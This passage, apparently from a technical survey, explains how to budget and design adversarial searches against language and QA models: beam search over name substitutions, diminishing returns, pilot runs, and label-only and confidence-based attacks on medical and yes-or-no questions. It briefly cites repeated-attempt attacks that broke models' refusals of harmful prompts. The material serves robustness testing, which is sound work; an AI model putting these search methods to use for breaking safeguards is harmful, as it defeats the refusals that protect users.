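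Their rule makes the beam grow by b questions at each step, so the first step expands one question, the second 1 + b, and the third 1 + 2b. At η evaluations per expanded question, ρ steps take η(ρ + bρ(ρ − 1)/2) evaluations. With b = 5, ρ = 6 and η = 256, that is 20,736, about three times as many as in the plain search.

*BeamAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and Wu, 2023) uses a compromise that takes less compute. It pools the previous beam with the new candidates and keeps the best K, so the beam width stays constant and the bound on compute does not change.

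The treaty example shows how the two rules differ. Suppose the search had never drawn Nepal and the second step had ended without a success. Plain beam search would keep the questions at 0.76 and 0.74. Both countries in each question have already been replaced, so the search would end there if it may replace each name only once. Zhu and colleagues' rule would keep the questions at 0.78 and 0.76. The question at 0.78 still contains Norway, and a third step could try three new countries in its place. But both questions contain Kenya, and the search would have dropped the Laos branch, where the success was. Zhao and colleagues' rule would keep that branch, along with the original question.

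Carrying earlier questions forward helps with name replacement because most questions contain few names, and the search can use its remaining evaluations on edits to an earlier question. In the two synonym studies, it also lets the search skip a word. Those searches go through the words in a fixed order, so when an earlier candidate survives a step, the current word stays unchanged in that candidate. Fazla and colleagues allow this explicitly by letting their search leave a word unchanged at any depth.

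In *Dive into Ambiguity*, Wang and colleagues (2026) take the idea further with a priority queue. They search for rewordings of a question that make a language model answer wrongly, and keep promising candidates in order of score, within a fixed number of attempts. They also warn that the candidates grow more alike as the search proceeds, because each new one is a small change to the best so far. Their proof assumes that the spread of the candidates shrinks at each step, apart from small disturbances, so it adds little to the observation. But the problem does occur in the treaty example, where questions naming Kenya take over the beam after two steps. A simple remedy would be to limit how many places in the beam can go to edits of the same parent question.

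### Common faults

**Duplicates.** The search can reach "Kenya, Laos" by replacing either Peru or Norway first. If it treats the two results as different, it evaluates the same question twice and may give it two places in the beam. In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drop duplicates before querying the model. They tested typed decision models, which return a probability, an option or a level instead of text.

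All the searches that Yoo and colleagues compared change each word at most once. Without that rule, a search can edit the same name repeatedly, so after six steps a question may differ from the original in only one or two names. The tester should then report how many names differ, since the number of steps overstates the size of the edit.

The search must score the same answer ŷ throughout. If a program instead uses the probability of whichever answer ranks first, and the model moves from 1921 at 0.80 to NoAnswer at 0.90, the program will compute a Δ of +0.10 and report an appropriate response as a model failure. Feng and colleagues avoided this by requiring the model to predict exactly the same span of the passage after every deletion. The search must also compare every edit with the probability for the original question. In the treaty example, "Ghana, Laos" scores 0.73, which is higher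 than the 0.71 of the question it was edited from but still below the original 0.80.

The search can stop at an invalid edit, in which case the tester doesn't know whether a valid one exists. About 16% of the successful name edits that Welbl and colleagues inspected were invalid. They often found several successful edits for the same question, so it is worth checking each success as it appears and resuming the search after a rejection. Another option is to check edits before scoring them. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a search in which a checker does this and discards unsuitable rewordings, but it has to check every candidate.

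Collecting several successful edits and choosing among them automatically is a weaker safeguard. Fazla and colleagues' search gathered between 5 and 30 successful edits per text and picked the one closest in meaning to the original by an automatic measure. Human graders still judged 30% of a sample nonsensical, including "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants." The search could also delete words, which probably explains some of the nonsense.

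Some models give slightly different probabilities when they receive the same question twice. A search that takes the highest of several thousand scores will tend to pick scores that are high by chance, and the condition Δ > 0 accepts any increase, however small. Hu and colleagues measured this noise by resending unchanged requests, and found wrong answers in 0.17% of the repeats. Their search stopped only when an answer was wrong by a margin of 0.1. They ran each final edit three more times and required at least two wrong answers. A name search could rerun the original question and the successful edit, and count a success only if Δ exceeds the usual variation between runs.

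Yoo and colleagues class beam search as deterministic, which is true when it scores every substitution. When it samples η replacements instead, the result depends on the random seed. Suppose ten of the 5,126 names in a pool would succeed for a given question. A single step with η = 256 has about a 40% chance of drawing at least one of them, so two testers with the same model, pool and settings could easily get different results for that question. The overall rate across thousands of questions will vary much less. Welbl and colleagues report one rate for each setting, without a seed or the spread between runs. Publishing the seed lets others repeat a search exactly, and running the search with several seeds shows how many of the results for individual questions depend on the draw.

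## Choosing the budget and the search procedure

A tester has to set the beam width b, the search depth ρ and the candidate cap η before the run, and can also choose a different search method. Welbl and colleagues measured how much more a search finds with a larger budget by running searches of several sizes on models that had not been trained against name swaps.

### What larger searches found

They attacked BERT Large on SQuAD2.0 and the smaller BERT Base on NewsQA, with four values of η. The table lists the results alongside the published bound on compute, b·ρ·η, and the tighter maximum.

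| η | Published bound | Tighter maximum | SQuAD2.0 success | Gain (points) | NewsQA success | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 960 | 832 | 44.0% | | 34.2% | |
| 64 | 1,920 | 1,664 | 50.3% | 6.3 | 34.7% | 0.5 |
| 128 | 3,840 | 3,328 | 52.7% | 2.4 | 36.4% | 1.7 |
| 256 | 7,680 | 6,656 | 54.7% | 2.0 | 37.3% | 0.9 |

The compute figures are for b = 5 and a search depth of ρ = 6. Welbl and colleagues give that depth for the 54.7% result and presumably used it for the other results.

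Sampling eight times as many candidates raised success by 10.7 points on SQuAD2.0 and by 3.1 points on NewsQA. The two columns differ in both model and dataset, so the figures don't show which one explains the smaller gain on NewsQA.

The smallest search did well for the little compute it used. It succeeded on 34% of SQuAD2.0 questions with η = 32 and a single step (ρ = 1). The largest search used up to 6,656 evaluations per question, and the smallest achieved 62% as many successes with 32. Allowing six steps at the same η raised the success rate by ten percentage points and required up to 800 more evaluations per question.

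Each additional success takes many more evaluations as η increases. On SQuAD2.0, raising η from 32 to 64 takes about 5,700 extra evaluations per additional success, raising it from 64 to 128 takes about 31,000, and raising it from 128 to 256 takes about 72,000. These estimates assume that every failed search uses its full allowance, and they leave out successful searches, which stop early.

The SQuAD2.0 curve may not be close to its limit. Welbl and colleagues repeated the searches with their second pool of names, which is the same size as the first. Success on SQuAD2.0 was 40.7%, 45.2%, 48.6% and 51.7%, so the last doubling still added 3.1 points. On NewsQA, each doubling added a little over one point. *LBA* (2026) and *PivotAttack* (2026) report that more recent attacks with access only to a model's label also do better with more queries.

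### Why the gains shrink

Suppose that a share p of the possible replacements would succeed for a given question. The chance that one random draw fails is 1 − p, and the chance that η independent draws all fail is (1 − p)^η. The search therefore finds at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − p)^η.

If p is 1%, the formula gives a success rate of 27.5% for 32 draws and 92.4% for 256. But it can't describe the SQuAD2.0 results if p is the same for every question. At η = 32, 44.0% of searches succeed and 56% fail. Using 256 draws amounts to running eight such searches, which would all fail with probability 0.56⁸, or about 1%.

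| η | Every question has p = 1% | Every question has p = 1.8%, to match 44.0% | Observed on SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 27.5% | 44.0% | 44.0% |
| 64 | 47.4% | 68.6% | 50.3% |
| 128 | 72.4% | 90.2% | 52.7% |
| 256 | 92.4% | 99.0% | 54.7% |

On NewsQA, the same calculation predicts 96.5% at η = 256, while the observed figure is 37.3%. The later steps of a beam search are not independent draws, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

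The more likely explanation is that questions differ greatly in vulnerability. If p is 10% for half of the questions and 0.02% for the other half, 32 draws succeed on nearly all of the first half and almost none of the second, for an overall rate of 48.6%. With 256 draws, the rate rises only to 52.5%, which is similar to the observed curve. A tester who used the average p of 5% would have predicted 80.6% for 32 draws and almost 100% for 256.

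Any error from using the average p makes the chance that every attempt fails look too low. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a theoretical paper on testing computer systems with repeated attempts, derives this from Jensen's inequality. That chance is a convex function of p, so its average over the questions is at least as high as its value at the average p.

The same pattern appears in other work on language models. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems and at 159 harmful prompts that models are supposed to refuse. For each problem or prompt, the chance of continued failure fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. The overall average usually improved much more slowly, following a power law, because a few items with very low success rates remained unsolved for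 a long time. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every prompt broke that model within the allowed attempts, so no unsolved items slowed the average. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives similarly slow convergence for success rates that follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1.

There is some direct evidence that reading-comprehension questions vary in how easy they are to break. Before any edits, BERT gave its answers an average probability of 72.9% on the questions that Welbl and colleagues' search broke, and 83.8% on the others. Part of this gap may arise because a lower starting probability has more room to rise. But BERT and RoBERTa also tended to fail on the same questions, which suggests that some questions are easier to break whichever model answers them.

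### Whether the curve has a ceiling

If some questions have no successful replacement, so that p is zero, the success rate levels off below 100% no matter how many names the search draws. If p is tiny but nonzero for those questions, the rate keeps rising slowly. A search with a limited budget generally can't distinguish these cases.

*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* compares two cases that both start with an average success rate of 10%. In one, the rates follow a beta distribution with no questions at zero, and success eventually reaches 100%. In the other, the rate is 19% for about half of the questions and zero for the rest, so success stops at 52.6%. After five attempts, the predicted success rates are 35.3% and 34.3%, a difference that would be hard to detect in an experiment of ordinary size.

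There are two simple ways to extend the SQuAD2.0 curve to larger budgets. If the gain halves with each further doubling, success would never pass 56.7%. If the share of failed searches instead keeps falling by a relative 4% or so per doubling, as it did in the last step, success would have no ceiling until the pool runs out. At η = 1,024, the two rules predict about 56% and 58%, so a tester would need up to four times the largest published budget to see a difference of two points.

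### Dividing a fixed budget

Many combinations of width, depth and candidates have about the same maximum cost, η(1 + b(ρ − 1)).

| Search | b | ρ | η | Maximum evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest published search | 5 | 6 | 256 | 6,656 |
| Wide beam, two steps | 25 | 2 | 256 | 6,656 |
| More candidates, two steps | 5 | 2 | 1,109 | 6,654 |
| Greedy, six steps | 1 | 6 | 1,109 | 6,654 |
| One step only | – | 1 | 6,656 | 6,656 |

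**Depth** should depend on how many names the question contains. If the search may replace each name only once, a question with two names can't use more than two steps. The largest published search would then stop after 1,536 evaluations and leave 5,120 unused. Raising η to 1,109 for such questions uses the same budget to try names that the search would otherwise never reach. More depth is worthwhile when questions contain several names and single substitutions seldom succeed. Besides using more compute, each additional swap adds another chance that a tagging error will spoil the question.

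More of the budget should go to candidate names when successful ones are rare. If one substitution in a thousand succeeds, 256 draws include at least one success 22.6% of the time, and 1,109 draws do so 67.0% of the time. For a question with one name, all of the budget should go to candidates.

The published figures also favour more candidates over a deeper search, though not conclusively. A single step of 32 draws produced 34 of the 44 points that the table gives for η = 32. The other ten came from a deeper search that also made up to 26 times as many draws, so either the depth or the extra draws could be responsible.

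Beam width matters when scores after one step poorly predict which questions will succeed after two. A tester can check this by recording which member of the beam led to each success. If it was nearly always the top-ranked question, a narrower beam would free evaluations for more candidates. If the fifth-ranked question led to success as often as the first, the beam is probably too narrow.

Fazla and colleagues tested several widths on 30 texts with a RoBERTa classifier. Width 10 used 531 queries per text and succeeded on 28 of the 30. Width 20 used 1,334 queries and succeeded on all of them. Width 35 used 3,090 queries and could not improve the success rate, but it raised their combined score for success and similarity to the original text from 0.47 to 0.50. They called width 100, at about 16,500 queries per text, impractical on limited hardware. However, they raised the cap on replacements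 along with the width, so it is unclear which of the two helped.

### Maximum and average cost

A search that stops at its first success usually costs less than its maximum. For independent draws with a limit of n, the average number used is

(1 − (1 − p)^n) / p.

With a limit of 256, the expected number of draws is about 92 for p = 1%, 10 for p = 10%, and almost 250 for p = 0.02%. In the invented dataset above, where half of the questions have p = 10% and half have p = 0.02%, the harder half would use 96% of the evaluations and yield about 5% of the successes.

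For planning, the failure rate therefore matters more than how quickly successful searches finish. The largest SQuAD2.0 search failed on 45.3% of questions. If each failure used all 6,656 evaluations, failures alone would average about 3,000 evaluations per question tested. A more robust model takes more compute to test with the same settings. Against RoBERTa, the same search failed on 65.5% of questions, which raises the average to about 4,400.

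The compute saved by early stopping also depends on how often the program checks for a success. If it scores all 256 candidates before checking, every success in the first step takes 256 evaluations. Checking after each batch of 32 would avoid most of those evaluations when p is high, and most hardware can still process a batch of 32 efficiently.

A tester who only wants to collect failures, perhaps to train on them, can also share one total budget across the dataset. Every question first gets a small search, and the program then uses the remaining budget on the unbroken ones. This works because a question still unbroken after 200 draws is probably harder to break than one still unbroken after 20. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) analyses a similar trade-off for language models attempting many problems, and relates success after repeated attempts to the number of problems solved within a given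 total budget. A tester measuring a success rate, however, should set every question's maximum by the same rule, because otherwise the rate depends on the order in which the program searched the questions.

Results from past searches can also reduce the number of evaluations. *BufferSearch* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2023) attacked text classifiers and recorded how much each replacement word lowered the model's confidence. It then used a statistical test to skip words that had rarely helped on earlier texts. With no limit on queries, it needed 32.6% fewer queries on average and had a competitive success rate. Its advantage in success rate was much larger under a tight limit, where it could use the saved queries to find successful attacks.

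The same idea could work for names if the search first tried those that fooled the model on earlier questions. But some names may succeed because they make faulty edits. For example, a program that learned to favour "every year" as a date would collect invalid successes. The tester should remove rejected edits from the record of successes before reusing it.

### Other search procedures

Beam search is one of several methods for attacking models through word substitution. Yoo and colleagues compared these methods using the same replacements and filters for each. They attacked text classifiers with substitutions meant to preserve meaning, and counted an attack as successful if the model's label changed. Their comparison therefore tests oversensitivity, and its success rates don't show how well the methods would work on question answering. Their measurements of compute are more useful, because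 compute depends mainly on the length of the text and the number of replacements.

They compared these procedures:

- **Greedy search**, or beam search with b = 1, here tries every allowed substitution at each step.
- **Word-importance ranking** first estimates how much each word matters, for example by deleting it and measuring the change in the model's confidence. It then goes through the words once, from most to least important, and gives each the substitute that works best.
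- **Genetic search** maintains a population of 60 edited texts. In each round it changes a random word in each one, then combines pairs of texts, with a preference for the more successful ones.
- **Particle swarm optimisation** also maintains 60 texts. It changes a word in each, then mixes the text with the best version found so far from that text and with the best version found by the whole group.

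Each cell below gives the success rate against BERT, followed by the average number of queries. Yoo and colleagues chose replacement words from near neighbours in a synonym-adjusted version of GloVe, a set of numerical word representations. The adjustment moves synonyms closer together. Yelp contains long customer reviews, MR short film reviews, and SNLI pairs of sentences for which the model predicts whether one follows from the other.

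| Procedure | Yelp | MR | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.5%, 810 | 20.6%, 35 | 19.8%, 7 |
| Beam search, b = 8 | 42.7%, 5,546 | 21.8%, 175 | 20.1%, 18 |
| Ranking by deletion | 33.7%, 189 | 17.0%, 29 | 18.5%, 22 |
| Genetic | 37.6%, 5,098 | 21.8%, 516 | 20.0%, 78 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2%, 20,279 | 21.8%, 2,413 | 20.1%, 1,248 |

On Yelp, beam search scored 3.2 points higher than greedy search but used nearly seven times as many queries. Particle swarm scored another 4.5 points higher, with almost four times as many queries as beam search. On the shorter texts, particle swarm did not improve on beam search. Genetic search never beat beam search in this table.

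These averages come from runs without a query limit and leave out the queries used on texts that the method failed to break. They can also make a better method look worse, because the extra texts it breaks are probably harder and raise its average. When Yoo and colleagues instead limited the queries per text, the ranking methods led on Yelp and MR at small budgets, and greedy and beam search overtook them at larger ones. On SNLI, ranking the words was not worth the queries it used.

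The choice of replacements mattered far more than the choice of search method. Greedy search succeeded on 39.5% of Yelp reviews with the GloVe neighbours and on 93.2% with replacements from HowNet, a database of word meanings. TextAttack is the software behind the benchmark, and its documentation page, *Benchmarking Search Algorithms for Generating NLP Adversarial Examples*, therefore recommends against directly comparing ready-made attacks with different constraints. A tester comparing two methods for a name search should likewise use the same pool of names for both.

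#### Growth with length

Let W be the number of replaceable words and T the number of substitutes for each. Greedy search tries about W·T edits per step and may need up to W steps, so the maximum number of edits it tries grows with W²·T. Beam search multiplies that number by the beam width b. Ranking fixes the order of the words in advance and tries the substitutes for each word only once, so the number of edits it tries grows with W·T. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the maximum for greedy search but only doubles it for ranking.

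For name swaps, W is the number of names in the question, which is usually very small, while T can be in the thousands. If each name may change only once, greedy search over a whole pool needs T·W(W + 1)/2 evaluations. Ranking needs W evaluations to order the names and another T·W to test the replacements.

| Replaceable items | Substitutes for each | Greedy search | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 name | 5,126 | 5,126 | 5,127 |
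| 2 names | 5,126 | 15,378 | 10,254 |
| 3 names | 5,126 | 30,756 | 15,381 |
| 100 ordinary words | 10 | 50,500 | 1,100 |

Ranking saves about 98% of the evaluations for the text of 100 words, a third for a question with two names, and none for a question with one. Most of the evaluations in a name search come from the size of the pool, so the cap η saves more than a different order would. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for inputs of a sentence or two, which seems right for questions with several names. Genetic and particle swarm search are less useful here because they combine partial edits from different texts, and a question with two names has few parts to combine.

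Ranking the names may still help when several share one allowance of η draws. The tester deletes each name in turn and runs the model once per deletion. If deleting a name barely changes the probability of the answer, the model is probably ignoring that name, so a search for undersensitivity should replace it first, reversing the usual order. The deletion of "Broncos" in Feng and colleagues' study suggests that such cases exist, but nobody seems to have tested this order in a name search.

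### Repeated substitutions in a recent system

*GraphRAG-LTM* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on depth from attacks on more modern systems, which retrieve passages for a question, expand them using a graph of facts extracted from the documents, and pass the result to a language model. The attacks edited the question to push the passages it originally retrieved down the ranking.

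In the version without access to the retriever's internals, the program replaced words with synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database. It kept a substitution only if the useful passages fell further and the question stayed close to the original by an automatic measure of meaning. On HotpotQA, with one retriever and Llama 3 8B, five rounds lowered the answers' average F1 from 52.3% to 37.6%. A version that used the retriever's gradients lowered it to 26.2%.

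F1 fell as the number of substitutions rose, then levelled off. Tang and colleagues also deleted 5% of the facts in the graph in these runs, but that probably explains little of the decline, because deleting the facts without editing the question lowered F1 by only three points in a related test with the same language model.

The levelling off supports a modest search depth, but it may have a different cause from the shrinking gains on SQuAD2.0. Tang and colleagues' search ends when no remaining synonym improves the attack and passes the similarity check, so a larger budget can go unused. A name search reaches a similar limit once it has replaced every name. Their budget corresponds to ρ because it counts accepted substitutions, each of which can take many queries to find, so the study doesn't help in choosing η. Its edits were also synonyms, which should have left the correct answer unchanged.

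### Setting a budget from a pilot run

Published settings are a poor guide for a new model, because the best division of the budget depends on how the model's vulnerable questions are distributed, which a small pilot can estimate. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) developed a method for predicting success after many attempts from a small number of them. They tested it on mathematics, coding and harmful-prompt datasets with 10,000 attempts per problem. Its forecasts were closer to the true rates than those of two earlier methods, one of which fitted a straight line on logarithmic axes and sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

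Kazdan and colleagues' method assumes that every attempt at a problem has the same chance of success. The first step of a name search nearly meets this condition because it draws replacements at random for one unchanged question. Later steps don't, because each depends on earlier results. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude methods of that kind, so the pilot needs a separate test of search depth.

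1. **Sort the questions.** Count the names in each question and look up the size of each pool. Where a question has one name and its pool fits within an affordable maximum, plan an exhaustive search.
2. **Draw single replacements.** Take about 200 of the other questions and set them aside from the main test. Score 64 random single substitutions for each, without stopping at the first success, and record how many succeed. This takes 12,800 evaluations, less than two full searches at the largest published setting.
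3. **Fit the spread of vulnerability.** Assume that p follows a beta distribution across questions, and choose its parameters α and β to make the recorded counts as likely as possible. The predicted success rate after k draws is 1 − B(α, β + k)/B(α, β), where B is the beta function. If the fit gave α = 0.2 and β = 2, for example, the prediction would be 45% for 32 draws, 52% for 64, 58% for 128 and 64% for 256.
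4. **Check the forecast.** Fit the curve again using only the first 16 draws per question, and compare its prediction for 64 draws with the result. If it misses by several points, don't rely on it for 256.
5. **Test depth and width.** Take the questions with at least two names that have survived so far, and spend 320 more evaluations on each in three ways: on further single substitutions, on a second step with b = 5 and η = 64, and on a second step with b = 1 and η = 320. Keep the division that breaks the most questions with valid edits.
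6. **Set the maximum.** Decide in advance how many evaluations an additional success is worth, and stop increasing η when the forecast exceeds that price. Multiply the expected failure rate by the maximum cost to check that the whole test is affordable.
7. **Run the main test without changing the settings.** Record the evaluation at which each success occurred. One run then shows how success grew with the number of evaluations, and the tester can report the average cost alongside the maximum.

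The forecast in step 3 is least reliable for the hardest questions. If 0.5% of replacements succeed for a question, 64 draws will miss all of them 73% of the time, but 256 draws will find at least one 72% of the time. In the pilot, such a question usually looks the same as one that no name can break. The beta distribution has no separate group for questions with p = 0, so it can predict continued gains where none exist. A cautious tester would treat its forecast as optimistic at large budgets and run the maximum budget on a few dozen of the questions that survived the pilot.

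Kazdan and colleagues also recommend giving more attempts to harder problems, because at large budgets the overall rate depends almost entirely on them. Their program always picks the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by fewest attempts. In a name search, this rule needs a limit on draws per question, because some questions may have no successful replacement. Their count would stay at zero, and the program would eventually use all of its remaining budget on them. A limit of perhaps 256 draws per question keeps most of the benefit.

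The pilot's results apply only to the model and pool used in it. A model retrained against the attack needs a new pilot and probably a larger search, because *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that a small beam search can make a defended model look much safer than it is.

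## Searching when the model returns only its answer

Beam search ranks unsuccessful edits by the probability the model gives to its original answer. Many commercial models return only text, without probabilities, which leaves the tester with hard-label access. Suppose B is the correct option in a multiple-choice question, and three different edits to option D lower the probability of B from 0.90 to 0.88, 0.70 and 0.51. A tester who could see those probabilities would keep the third edit and build on it, but one who sees only the answers gets B three times and cannot rank the edits. A beam of five would then hold five arbitrary edits, and the search would amount to adding substitutions at random.

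For undersensitivity, hard-label access also changes the definition of success. Welbl and colleagues required the probability of the old answer to rise, which a tester who sees only the answer cannot check. In the treaty example, the probability of 1921 never fell below 0.64, so the tester would see 1921 after all nine edits. Without that requirement, the first edit succeeds, so no search is needed. Measuring how often the model keeps its answer after random edits is then more informative than searching, unless kept answers are rare.

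The methods below all test oversensitivity instead, so a search succeeds when the model's answer changes. Without the model's probabilities, testers can use what they know about the names to choose which to sample, estimate a promising direction from several trial edits, or prompt the model for a confidence estimate.

### Sampling by distance from the correct answer

In *Assessing biomedical knowledge robustness in large language models by query-efficient sampling attacks*, Xian, Lee and colleagues (2024) replaced the name of a drug or disease in a wrong option of a medical exam question. In one example, a man has chest pain on exertion, and the correct option, B, is metoprolol and a statin, with nitroglycerin as needed. Option C is metoprolol and ranolazine. When the search replaced the metoprolol in option C with N-acetylglucosamine, an amino sugar, the model (Flan-T5-large) changed its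 answer from B to D, which was unedited.

The replacements came from two public databases, one with about 2,300 drugs approved in the United States and one with about 9,800 diseases. The questions came from MedQA-USMLE, which has long case histories from American exams, and MedMCQA, which has short questions from Indian exams.

The search works as follows:

1. Tag the names in the options and keep those of the chosen type, drugs or diseases.
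2. Separate the name in the correct option, which Xian and colleagues call the key, from the names in the wrong options.
3. Among the names in the wrong options, choose the one closest in meaning to the key. This is the name to replace.
4. Draw a replacement from the pool, which excludes the key, and run the model on the edited question.
5. If the model answers wrongly, stop and record a success. Otherwise remove that replacement from the pool and return to step 4, until the budget runs out.

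Every draw replaces the same name, so the search never combines edits. The draws need not be uniform, however. Xian and colleagues placed the names in an embedding, which represents each name as a list of numbers so that names with related meanings lie close together. They then drew the name e_j with probability

p_j = h(k, e_j)^n / Σ_i h(k, e_i)^n,

where k is the key and h is the cosine distance, or one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers. The tester chooses the exponent n. A negative n favours names close to the key, zero gives every name the same chance, and a positive n favours distant names. For an invented pool of three names, the probabilities would be:

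| Distance from the key | n = −5 | n = −1 | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96.9% | 57.1% | 33.3% | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| 0.4 | 3.0% | 28.6% | 33.3% | 28.6% | 3.0% |
| 0.8 | 0.1% | 14.3% | 33.3% | 57.1% | 96.9% |

The exponent must be larger in magnitude for a real pool because distant names vastly outnumber near ones. If 10 diseases lie at distance 0.2 and 9,790 at distance 0.8, n = −1 draws one of the near names only 0.4% of the time, compared with 51% for n = −5 and 99.9% for n = −10. Xian and colleagues tried values from −50 to 50, and most of the values they chose had a magnitude between 5 and 30, whether positive or negative. The budget for each question does not include the runs needed to find a good n. They also tried taking the nearest names in order, which did about as well and leaves no exponent to tune.

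### Estimating a direction from trial edits

Xian and colleagues compared their sampling with DiscreteZOO, a search that Berger and colleagues published in 2021. It starts from the original name e₀, tries M other names e_i, and estimates a gradient from the changes in the model's output F:

ĝ = (1/M) Σ_i (F(e_i) − F(e₀)) (e_i − e₀) / ‖e_i − e₀‖².

The program moves from e₀ to e₀ − λĝ, where λ is the step size. That point usually doesn't match a real name exactly, so the program uses the nearest real name as its next replacement.

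This estimate has a weakness under hard-label access. If F records only whether the answer is right, every difference is zero until a trial name changes the answer, and that name is already a successful edit. The estimate can guide the search only if F is more detailed. Xian and colleagues' general procedure allows either a numerical loss or a direct comparison of answers.

The trial names also use up the budget, and the method needs at least three queries. Xian and colleagues tried two, five and ten trial names. With two, the success rate leveled off early, while larger numbers slowed the initial rise but led to more successes in the end.

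### Results with one query and with eight

The table shows four of the sixteen combinations of model and question type that Xian and colleagues tested at both budgets. All four use MedMCQA. Each cell gives the success rate with one query, then with eight. The direction-estimating search has only the eight-query rate. Both this search and the distance-weighted sampling use CODER, an embedding trained on medical terms.

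| Model and questions | Random | Near the key (n < 0) | Far from the key (n > 0) | Estimated direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-xl, diseases | 23.8%, 47.1% | 25.7%, 61.7% | 31.8%, 49.0% | 45.8% |
| Flan-UL2, diseases | 15.7%, 39.2% | 25.5%, 49.5% | 17.7%, 31.6% | 41.3% |
| MedAlpaca-7B, drugs | 13.9%, 27.9% | 16.2%, 37.1% | 15.9%, 30.1% | 42.6% |
| Palmyra-Med-20B, diseases | 15.4%, 41.1% | 20.1%, 48.4% | 11.9%, 39.6% | 46.3% |

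With eight queries, sampling near the key beat the direction-estimating search in 13 of the 16 combinations, even when that search could use the better of two embeddings. Sampling's three losses were all on medical models. The largest was on drug questions with MedAlpaca, where sampling reached 37.1% and the other search 42.6%. With a general-purpose embedding instead of CODER, the advantage of sampling shrank on Flan-T5-xl and reversed on MedAlpaca.

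Xian and colleagues count a success only when the model answered the original question correctly, so the natural denominator is the number of questions it got right. They give no explicit formula, but the denominator can't be all questions, because Flan-T5-xl originally answered only 26.1% of the MedMCQA disease questions correctly and the reported success rate is 61.7%. If 61.7% of the correct answers changed, accuracy fell from 26.1% to about 10%.

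Some published examples do not fit the definition, though. In one, a patient has the pinpoint pupils and slow breathing of an opioid overdose, so the correct answer is naloxone. The model's answer changes from phentolamine to methadone, and both are wrong.

Flan-T5-xl's accuracy of 26.1% is barely better than guessing among four options. Many of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which almost any change to the question might alter, so its 61.7% is poor evidence of how robust a model's medical knowledge is. The results for JSL-MedLM3-8Bv2, a medical version of Llama 3, are better evidence. It answered 77.1% of disease questions correctly, and a single random replacement made 9.5% of those answers wrong, compared with 18.5% for a replacement drawn near the key. But all the models in this study are old, including GPT-3.5, so the rates are little evidence about current ones.

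### Stopping near the bend

Xian and colleagues also varied the budget up to 100 queries per question. The success rate rose quickly and then levelled off. For Flan-T5-xl on the disease questions, the first random draw made 23.8% of the correct answers wrong, but each of the next seven added only 3.3 percentage points on average. As on SQuAD2.0, this is probably because some questions were much easier to attack successfully than others.

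They advise running queries up to the bend in the curve, after which extra queries add little. This makes sense for someone who wants to collect many failures with few queries. For someone measuring robustness, stopping there misses questions that are hard but possible to break, so the budget should appear next to the success rate. The position of the bend depends on the model, the embedding and n, so a tester has to find it in a pilot.

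The best method can change as the budget grows. On Flan-UL2's disease questions, distant names did slightly better than random ones with one query (17.7% against 15.7%) but much worse with eight (31.6% against 39.2%). A few names, including N-acetylglucosamine and some rare chromosome disorders, account for most of the distant names' successes. These names work on many questions, so they are good first guesses. But if one obscure name fails on a question, a similar one will probably fail too.

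### Whether the new option is really wrong

Xian and colleagues suggest that near names succeed because the model cannot tell them from the key. In one of their examples, the key is "diabetes II" (type II diabetes), the new option is "diabetes", and they count choosing "diabetes" as a failure. But everybody with type II diabetes has diabetes, so the new option is also true. The key is still the better answer if the question asks for the most specific diagnosis, but if it only asks what condition the patient has, both options are correct and the edit is invalid.

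The search excludes only the key itself from the pool, so it can draw a broader term. A negative n makes such draws more likely, and some of its advantage may come from them. Random draws from 9,800 diseases will seldom include a near-synonym, so this fault can't explain much of the 47.1% for random sampling on Flan-T5-xl. It could explain some of the 14.6 points that sampling near the key added.

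Other published examples have similar problems. In one, a woman has symptoms of an overactive thyroid, and the question asks which further finding would suggest a different cause from the one proposed. The search replaced "fine tremor" with "nonpuerperal galactorrhea" (producing milk without a recent birth), and the model chose it. The model's answer is defensible, because this can be a sign of a pituitary tumour, which would be a different cause. Another question asks for a sedative-hypnotic, a type of sleeping drug. The edit replaced the correct answer, zolpidem, with N-acetylglucosamine, which left no correct option.

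A tester can reduce these faults by removing broader and narrower terms for the key from the pool and by confirming that the edit has not altered the correct option. A clinician should still read a sample of the successes. Reporting near and random draws separately would also show how much of the result depends on the riskier edits.

### Asking the model for its confidence

A model that doesn't return its probabilities may still output a confidence when prompted for one. *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) uses these confidences to guide a search. The first prompt requests several guesses at the answer (six for yes-or-no questions), and the second requests a confidence in each, from "lowest" to "highest". Each guess earns one to five points according to its confidence, and an answer's score is roughly its share of all the points. If the guesses of "true" earn 18 points and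 those of "false" earn 6, "true" scores about 0.75; the exact formula includes some small constants. Combining several guesses gives a finer scale than the five confidence levels alone.

The search then replaces up to five words with synonyms, one after another, and keeps a replacement if it lowers the score of the original answer. This search is greedy, but the same score could rank the questions in a beam.

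Formento and colleagues tested it on two text classification datasets and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning. On StrategyQA, it changed 45.7% of Llama 3 8B's correct answers, compared with 29.7% for SSPAttack, a label-only method. Its successful attacks took 11 queries on average, compared with 20 for SSPAttack. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, the two methods' success rates were 19.7% and 9.7%. Each score takes two prompts, so a tester should count both when comparing how much compute the methods use.

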